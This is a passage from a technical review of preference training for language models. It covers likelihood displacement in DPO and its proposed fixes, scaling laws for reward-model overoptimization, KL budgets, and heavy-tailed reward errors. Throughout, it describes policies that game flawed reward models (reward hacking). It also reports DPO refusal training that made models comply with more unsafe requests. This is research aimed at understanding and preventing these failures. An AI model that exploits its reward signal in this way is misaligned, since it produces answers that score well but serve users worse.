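$$\Delta\,\text{logit}(z) \;\propto\; W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

The chosen token's gain is the squared length of its unembedding minus the inner product of that unembedding with the rejected token's. The more similar the two unembeddings are, the less the chosen token gains, and other tokens whose unembeddings align with the difference between those two can gain more.

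Suppose each unembedding has only two entries, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic. "Never" is then a stronger version of "No", and the difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). Moving $h$ by that amount gives:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.0035 |
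| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown from 16 to 118, so the preference loss has fallen, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer because moving away from "Never" means moving away from negative words in general. If the rejected word had been "Yes", the same calculation would have lowered "No" to 0.68 and raised "Never" to 0.32, which is a benign displacement. The example keeps the unembeddings fixed, but in real training they change too. This pushes the chosen token's probability back up, so displacement is not inevitable.

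A response of more than one token has a hidden embedding at each position, and all positions share the same unembeddings. When training lowers the probability of a token in the rejected response, it changes those unembeddings, which affects each position of the chosen response in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. If the responses are similar, making the rejected one less likely therefore tends to make the chosen one less likely too. Raising the probability of the chosen response's tokens counteracts this, because the hidden embeddings at its positions are also similar to one another.

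In the full theorem by Razin and colleagues, each of these inner products has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. They found that the coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined. Setting them all to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{k}^{w},\; \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{k}^{w} \Big\|^2$$

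Here $h_k^w$ and $h_{k'}^l$ are the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means the responses are more similar and predicts a larger fall. Suppose the chosen embeddings sum to (2, 1). The score is −5 if the rejected embeddings sum to (−1, 2), 0 if they also sum to (2, 1), and 5 if they sum to (4, 2), which points in the same direction but is twice as long. The score therefore depends on length as well as content, and in real datasets the rejected response in a high-scoring pair is often longer than the chosen one.

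The derivation treats hidden embeddings as numbers that training can adjust freely, although in a real network they all depend on the same weights. To check whether CHES still works in practice, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by their CHES scores, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In all three models, the higher a group's scores, the more the log-likelihood of its chosen responses fell, and training on the lowest-scoring group made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the falls.

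### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The more worrying experiment used whole responses. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

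DPO reduced both the loss and the refusal rate, even though the models were being trained only to refuse. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. These drops did not come from competing training for helpfulness, a common cause of reduced safety in preference training.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pair was like "No" and "Never". Training made one refusal less likely, which also made the other less likely and shifted probability to answers that complied. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs in which both responses complied, refusal rates fell about as much as with the full dataset.

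They then compared three remedies. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen responses prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding the term did. The third used responses from various other models, labelled by people, and led to neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. All three results fit the explanation, since a pair can only teach a model to refuse if one response refuses and the other doesn't.

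However, filtering worked for Razin and colleagues only when they kept no more than 15% of the pairs. When they kept more, refusals fell again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Their alternative, ComPO, makes small random changes to the weights, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and combines the yes-or-no results into an update. It therefore tests directly for both effects, which a larger DPO margin doesn't guarantee. But the test covers only the two responses in the pair, so it doesn't show how the probabilities of other responses change.

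### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also occur when the two responses have little in common. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) describes an earlier analysis in which Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland found what they call the squeezing effect. This effect follows from the softmax function alone and also appears in ordinary logistic regression.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $y_l$ with a step of size $\eta$, and that it can adjust each logit separately. The logits then change by:

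$$\Delta\,\text{logit}(z) = \eta\big(\pi(z) - \mathbb{1}[z = y_l]\big)$$

The second term is 1 for the rejected token and 0 for the rest. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows one step with $\eta = 2$, first against an unlikely token and then against the most likely one.

| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
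|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.752 | 0.289 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.206 | 0.585 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.041 | 0.115 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.011 |

Pushing down A frees a lot of probability, and all the other tokens gain. Pushing down D frees almost none, yet A gains 15 points because B and C lose probability. If B belongs to the chosen response, pushing down D therefore makes part of that response less likely, even though B is nothing like D.

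The two effects raise the probability of different tokens. When the responses are similar, probability moves to tokens that line up with the difference between them, which can include tokens that were unlikely before, whereas squeezing raises the probability of the token that was already most likely. Squeezing also can't explain the "No" and "Never" experiment. When two one-token answers follow the same prompt, the $\pi(z)$ terms from the chosen and rejected tokens cancel, leaving only the direct pushes on those two tokens. The terms stop cancelling once the responses diverge and their next-token probabilities differ, so squeezing is a problem of longer responses.

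Mouiche and Bahi measured how log-likelihoods changed in Pythia-410M, a small model, after DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. The log-likelihood of rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of chosen responses by 11.90, while that of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85. Results for other models varied widely. On the same dataset, the log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B and by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B.

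### Keeping the chosen response likely

An obvious remedy is to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, or even to raise it. Shi and colleagues tested whether higher is always better, in which case the best models would give chosen responses a high likelihood and rejected responses a low one. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and tried six settings for each loss. The hinge loss stops training on a pair once the chosen response leads the rejected one by a fixed amount.

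As the likelihood of the chosen responses increased, win probability rose and then fell, usually peaking in the middle of the range. A curve with one bend fitted the results with a typical error about 25% lower than a straight line's. Such a curve always fits at least as well as a line, but a gain of this size suggests a real turning point. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because its correlation with likelihood was weak and not statistically significant in either model.

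Which side of the peak is better depends on the task. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood were more accurate on two sets of factual questions, while models that gave them a lower likelihood wrote more varied answers. Shi and colleagues argue that some variety helps a model with unfamiliar prompts, but too much adds irrelevant or nonsensical words.

One of two proposed signs that the likelihood of preferred answers has fallen too far is a reversal in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point in the answer. As the probability of the preferred one falls from 0.8 to 0.5, entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit. If further training lowers that probability to 0.2, entropy returns to 0.72 bits, but the other token is now more likely. In the DPO and IPO runs, top-10 entropy rose and then fell, and the turning point often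 coincided with the peak in win probability.

The other sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. In the hinge-loss runs, entropy kept rising, but the top ten lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. If their share falls from 99% to 90%, plain sampling picks a token outside the top ten about once every ten tokens instead of once every hundred. Shi and colleagues warn that a model may then switch languages in the middle of an answer. A developer who logs both entropy and the top-ten share would catch either pattern.

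The judge was a reward model, so human judges might have placed the peak at a different likelihood. Both the judge and the test prompts are private. The study is good evidence that the highest likelihood is not a safe target, but weaker evidence about which level is best.

### What the remedies give up

The most common fix adds a supervised term to the preference loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

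According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron used a training term that makes the model imitate the chosen responses. The model also imitates their faults, and a chosen response only has to be better than one alternative. In DPO runs with three values of β and four of λ, Shi and colleagues found that the term changed win probability only when it changed the likelihood of chosen responses, and that raising this likelihood too far could again make the answers worse.

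Several other methods weaken the push against the rejected response. They all fit one formula, in which $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - c\,r_l)$$

Ordinary DPO has $c = 1$. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets $c$ slightly below 1 for every pair, either as a fixed value or on a schedule. Yang and colleagues compare one training step of their method with one step of DPO from the same weights. Their method's result minus DPO's is $(1-c)\,u_1$ for the average log-likelihood of chosen responses and $(1-c)\,u_2$ for a smoothed version of implicit-reward accuracy. $u_1$ is positive when the gradients of the two responses' log-likelihoods point in similar directions, so that lowering one log-likelihood also lowers the other. $u_2$ is an inner product of the same gradients minus the squared length of the rejected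 response's gradient, and it is usually negative.

In a supervised Llama 3-8B model, 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs had a positive $u_1$ and 82% had a negative $u_2$. A smaller $c$ therefore makes chosen responses more likely but the pairs harder to tell apart. Some chosen and rejected responses are very similar, and in one UltraFeedback pair both are the same single word. Setting $c$ above 1 is risky, because at 1.05 the model soon produced unreadable text.

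The gains in quality were small. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10, DPO gave Llama 3-8B a score of 6.51. The best of 16 versions of DPO-Shift reached 6.74, but nine scored lower than DPO. With Qwen 2-7B, only three of the 16 beat DPO. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift had a perplexity of 4.5 on chosen responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO, but that shows only that the method keeps those responses likely, as it was designed to. In their win-rate test, the judge had to reward closeness to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

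Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, lowers $c$ as the rejected response becomes less likely. It computes $c = \sigma(50(s - 0.10))$, where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. At $s = 0.20$, $c$ is 0.99 and training is almost the same as DPO. At $s = 0.02$, $c$ is 0.02, so the push that causes squeezing nearly stops. They compared several methods on Pythia-410M, including Cal-DPO, which steers implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Their results are given as changes in log-likelihood from the starting model, not multiplied by β.

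| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same margin, but IPO lowered the log-likelihood of unrelated responses by over five times as much. DPO-Shift hardly helped in this test. Gate-DPO's margin was about 40% smaller than DPO's, which matters only if the extra margin would have improved the answers. There is little evidence on whether it would. With GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, the gated models beat their ungated counterparts in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52% to 69%, but the comparisons all used the same 30 prompts. With 30 independent verdicts, a win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

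A third way to set $c$ is to check whether the pair has already reached a target margin. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, do this for models that answer questions about images. They worry that a model whose correct visual descriptions become less likely will fall back on phrases that are common in text and describe things the image doesn't show. The target $\tau$ grows with the combined length of the two responses, and training limits $c$ to the range from 0 to 1:

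$$c = \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l}$$

With a target of 2, a chosen reward of 0.5 and a rejected reward of −3, the true margin is 3.5 and $c$ is 0.5. The margin in the loss is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3, which equals the target. It stays there however far the rejected response falls, so the push to raise the chosen response doesn't fade as it does in DPO. ACPO therefore moves towards imitating the chosen responses, much like the supervised term. Huang and colleagues report that ACPO reversed the fall in chosen rewards and generally beat other methods on tests of hallucination and general ability, using InternVL3 models and about 320,000 private preference pairs.

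Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which DPO is derived. KL divergence belongs to a family of measures that all have this form:

$$D_f(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t), \qquad t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible response or only the responses in the dataset. When it covers only the dataset, the penalty on each response is smallest where $f$ is lowest. For KL divergence, $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best policy under this narrower penalty cuts the probability of every response in the dataset, including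 the chosen ones, to about 37% of its starting value or less.

They therefore require $f$ to have its minimum at 1 or above, and choose $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$. The resulting method, SquaredPO, is DPO with β divided by $t$ for each response. If a chosen response falls to a tenth of its starting probability, its effective β becomes ten times as large, which pulls it back more strongly toward that starting probability. The condition is necessary for avoiding displacement, but nobody has proved it sufficient. In their experiments, chosen responses still became less likely, though by much less than with DPO.

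They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

DPO was clearly over-optimized after two epochs. SquaredPO avoided this but never did much better than the starting model, perhaps because its training stops sooner. With β at 0.01, as in these runs, if the rejected response has lost 5 nats and the chosen one hasn't changed, the DPO margin is only 0.05. SquaredPO's margin is 7.4, so its loss is already close to zero. Some of its robustness may come from this early stop, which a developer could also get from DPO with a larger β or fewer steps. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune the settings for their own method, so it may have room to improve.

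### When a falling log-probability is a warning

Developers can often ignore a modest fall in the likelihood of preferred answers. An open-ended request has many good answers, and a policy can shift from one to another without harm, even though the first becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has improved many models there. Shi and colleagues even associate a slightly lower likelihood with better answers.

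The same fall in a preferred answer's probability is more serious when a prompt has few acceptable answers, as with a refusal, a tool name or a category label, because the lost probability then goes to wrong answers. Tang's customer-service actions are an example. Preference pairs with very similar responses are also a concern. A developer can find them before training by computing CHES scores, which takes one pass over the dataset.

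A fall in an answer's log-probability should be measured per token. A loss of 12 nats over a 200-token answer is 0.06 nats per token, so each token keeps about 94% of its probability on average. The same loss over a five-token tool call leaves each token with about 9% on average. In the DPO runs by Pipano and colleagues, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, so waiting for a recovery is unlikely to help. If top-10 entropy is also falling, or the top ten tokens are losing probability to other tokens, there is good reason to stop and test an earlier checkpoint.

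These numbers don't show which responses have become more likely. To find out, a developer has to sample answers to the training prompts before and after DPO and compare them. In the refusal experiment, a few dozen samples would have shown that the model had started to comply. The check is also worthwhile when the chosen log-probability is steady, because the model in Yuan's runs began to invent category labels while that log-probability barely changed.

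## Reward-model scores and distance from the starting model

A DPO log covers only the responses in the dataset, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores the policy's own answers, including ones nobody anticipated. The reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grows. Developers would like to know how large this divergence can get before the answers get worse, but collecting human judgements throughout many training runs is too expensive.

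### A larger reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost of human labeling by using a reward model instead. They treated the score from InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward, as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold reward during optimization. Scores are set so that the starting policy averages zero, and the gold reward has a variance of 1.

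They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n, which means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the distribution of the answers a user receives, so it also has a KL divergence from the starting model. To calculate it, let $u$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower. The log-ratio of the two densities is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and under best-of-n the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. This gives:

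$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-16 sampling, the divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same score, so the true divergence is lower if the model often produces the same response more than once.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward $R$ followed a simple curve when they plotted it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

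$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve has a slope of $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak distance, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the peak reward.) The reinforcement-learning curve has a slope of $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is β times that distance.

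As an illustration, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, while α is 0.45 and β is 0.15 for reinforcement learning:

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples, best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 1.84 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3.62 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5.91 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 10.0 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 54.6 | | | 1.11 |
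| 200 | | | 0.74 |

With these constants, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples, and reinforcement learning peaks at 54.6 nats. Best-of-n would lose its whole gain at four times the divergence at its peak, and reinforcement learning at 7.4 times.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment with 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the results fitted the formula's prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain, and it can't be right for very small distances because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. The proxy scores kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$, but none of the formulas the researchers tried predicted them well.

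### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and led to less over-optimization. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 would move the peak from 55 nats to 245 and raise the peak gold reward from 1.11 to 1.88. A small error in a fitted β can therefore cause a large error in the predicted stopping point.

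Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since proxies trained on fewer did hardly better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a much higher gold reward.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Because the study tested only these two sizes, a trend could still exist.

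Independent normal noise can't make the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

In these experiments, the KL penalty meant to prevent this didn't improve the trade-off. At any given KL divergence, runs with and without a penalty had about the same gold reward. The penalty only made a run settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. At the same divergence, runs with a penalty also had higher proxy scores, which made them look better than they were. This is evidence against relying on the penalty alone, since developers still have to measure quality to choose a good weight for it. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

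Collecting new comparisons during training may do more. If a developer divides the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$. In the illustration, taking four steps to the same total distance of 7.39 would add 1.54 to the original peak of 1.11. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same at every step and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and they expect it to fail once the steps become too short.

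Another remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each response and training uses their average or lowest score. In the earlier example, a reward model gives a score of 10 to a rare phrase whose quality is −3. If only one of four reward models has this flaw and the others score the phrase at −3, the average is 0.25 and the lowest score is −3. The average would still rank the phrase slightly above an ordinary response, but the lowest score would rule it out. If all four models learned the flaw from the same data, neither method would help. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose paper they cite, write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

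### The same hump without a reward model

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet they produce a similar curve. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of β, with smaller values allowing a larger KL divergence from the starting model. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

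With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. In most of the runs with loose limits on KL divergence, it peaked after only a quarter of the first epoch. The smallest model drifted furthest from its starting point and began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to over-optimization, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. With DPO and SLiC, the same rise and fall appeared in a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

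The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but don't show which formula describes it better.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that these losses don't constrain responses outside the dataset. To observe this, they built a small tree-shaped environment with three possible actions at each step, where they could compute the probability of every path. They trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair. Training with each of the three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths absent from the training data.

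### How much optimization the data can support

The curves by Gao and colleagues show that more comparisons help, but they don't include a formula for the size of the effect. Aouad and colleagues derived one from the simplified model already mentioned, in which each response's true reward is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. Suppose a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most $K$ can improve on the starting model's average reward by no more than:

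$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof establishes the two limits separately. The policy can gain reward only by shifting probability towards responses whose rewards happen to be high. An inequality from information theory caps the gain from a shift of $K$ nats at $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive number $t$. The cap is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 16, this is 1.92 standard deviations. Perfect selection among 16 normal draws averages 1.77, so best-of-n comes close to the limit.

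The number of responses in the data sets the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the data gives an average reward. Even perfect use of the data can at best find the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

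Aouad and colleagues also show that the gain can come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when $K$ and $M$ are large. The method is to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks them completely, and then choose from the top of the ranking.

If every response is relevant, ten times as much labelling raises the data limit by only about 8%, from 5.16 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons to 5.59 with three million.

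The theorem predicts that true reward will plateau, but not that it will fall. In the proof that the ceiling is attainable, the proxy score for each response is its average true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. Any decline after the peak must therefore come from the ways a trained reward model differs from this ideal proxy.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from a small Qwen3 model and formed up to 300,000 pairs. On between 600 and 300,000 of these, they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They then fitted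 four formulas to ten versions of the smallest proxy, each trained on a different number of comparisons:

| Peak gold reward grows with | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The experiment rules out fast growth but barely distinguishes between the first two formulas. $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is almost a straight line over that range. The square root fitted the larger proxies slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. With random errors in a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

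Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget $K$ that grows in step with $\log(pM)$. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can allow about 2.3 more nats. The formula doesn't give the starting value, because nobody knows $p$. If only 1% of responses are relevant, the data limit for 300,000 comparisons drops from about 13 nats to 8.7. Reinforcement learning also improves less per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n, so it may need a much larger budget for the same gain. A developer would therefore have to find a good budget once by measuring quality, and could then use the formula to adjust it for more data.

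Nobody has yet tested the formula with human labels or a trained policy. The largest number of samples in the experiment corresponds to only 8 nats, below the 13 nats at which the larger datasets might no longer be enough.

### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence doesn't show whether a move away from the starting model was an improvement. Choosing the worst of 16 responses would give very different answers from choosing the best, but both have a divergence of 1.84 nats, because the derivation above also holds when the ranking is reversed.

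The KL divergence from the starting model also depends on how likely a behaviour was at the start, which has little to do with how much it matters. If the starting model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly!", a policy that always does so and otherwise answers as before has moved by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the starting model gives the correct dose of a medicine 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time, a policy that always gives the dangerous dose has moved by only 2.3 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

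This also limits how well a KL penalty can counter flaws in a reward model. In the rare-flaw example, the starting model uses the overrated phrase in one response in a hundred, so a policy could use it in every response with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. If the starting model used it in one response in a million, the policy would need 13.8 nats. A KL penalty therefore works best against flaws that the starting model almost never triggers, provided that the extra reward isn't large enough to outweigh the penalty.

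KL divergence is also a poor way to compare training methods. As the illustrative curves show, 10 nats can be well past the peak for best-of-n and well before it for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

A large enough reward can justify almost any penalty, so the protection depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), analysed this by writing the proxy reward as true quality plus an error $X$. The error has a heavy tail if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential:

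$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If true quality has a light tail, these policies are no better than the starting model. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

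The proof constructs such a policy by copying the starting model but raising the share of responses with an error above some threshold $T$ to, say, $10/T$. These few responses add at least about 10 to the average score. The table shows the policy's distance from the starting model, in nats, for a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above $T$ is $1/T^3$, and for an exponential tail, where it is $e^{-T}$.

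| Threshold $T$ | Share of responses above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.68 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain while staying closer and closer to the starting model, by producing more extreme responses less often. In the last row, 99.99% of its answers are the same as before, so average quality has barely changed. With the exponential tail, the distance from the starting model stays near 10 nats.

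By contrast, if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the KL penalty makes the quality of the best policy grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast between heavy and light tails when, instead of using a KL penalty, they keep all responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of those responses returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises.

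They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and would gain only 0.019 in average reward. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't follow from the scores it states.)

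Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these two reward models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function would prevent this particular failure.

A reward model with light-tailed error can still be unsafe, because the guarantee requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues accept that this is probably false in practice. In the rare-flaw example, the error on the phrase is only 13 points, but it ruins the policy because it always occurs together with low quality.

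### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, the share of fixed response pairs that it ranks in the same order as people do. Accuracy is a reasonable first check, since a reward model that ranks most pairs incorrectly would push the policy in the wrong direction. But rare errors have little effect on accuracy. In the rare-flaw example, the flaw determines what the policy ends up writing, but only about 2% of random pairs contain the overrated phrase, so a reward model without the flaw would be at most about two percentage points more accurate.

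In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. This matters because a reinforcement-learning update depends on the differences between the scores of responses that the policy writes. They measure these differences by the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

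Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. A strong policy writes A 49.9% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.2%. A weak policy writes A 10% of the time, B 40% and C 50%.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance, strong policy | Variance, weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0045 | 0.56 |
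| Reward model 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

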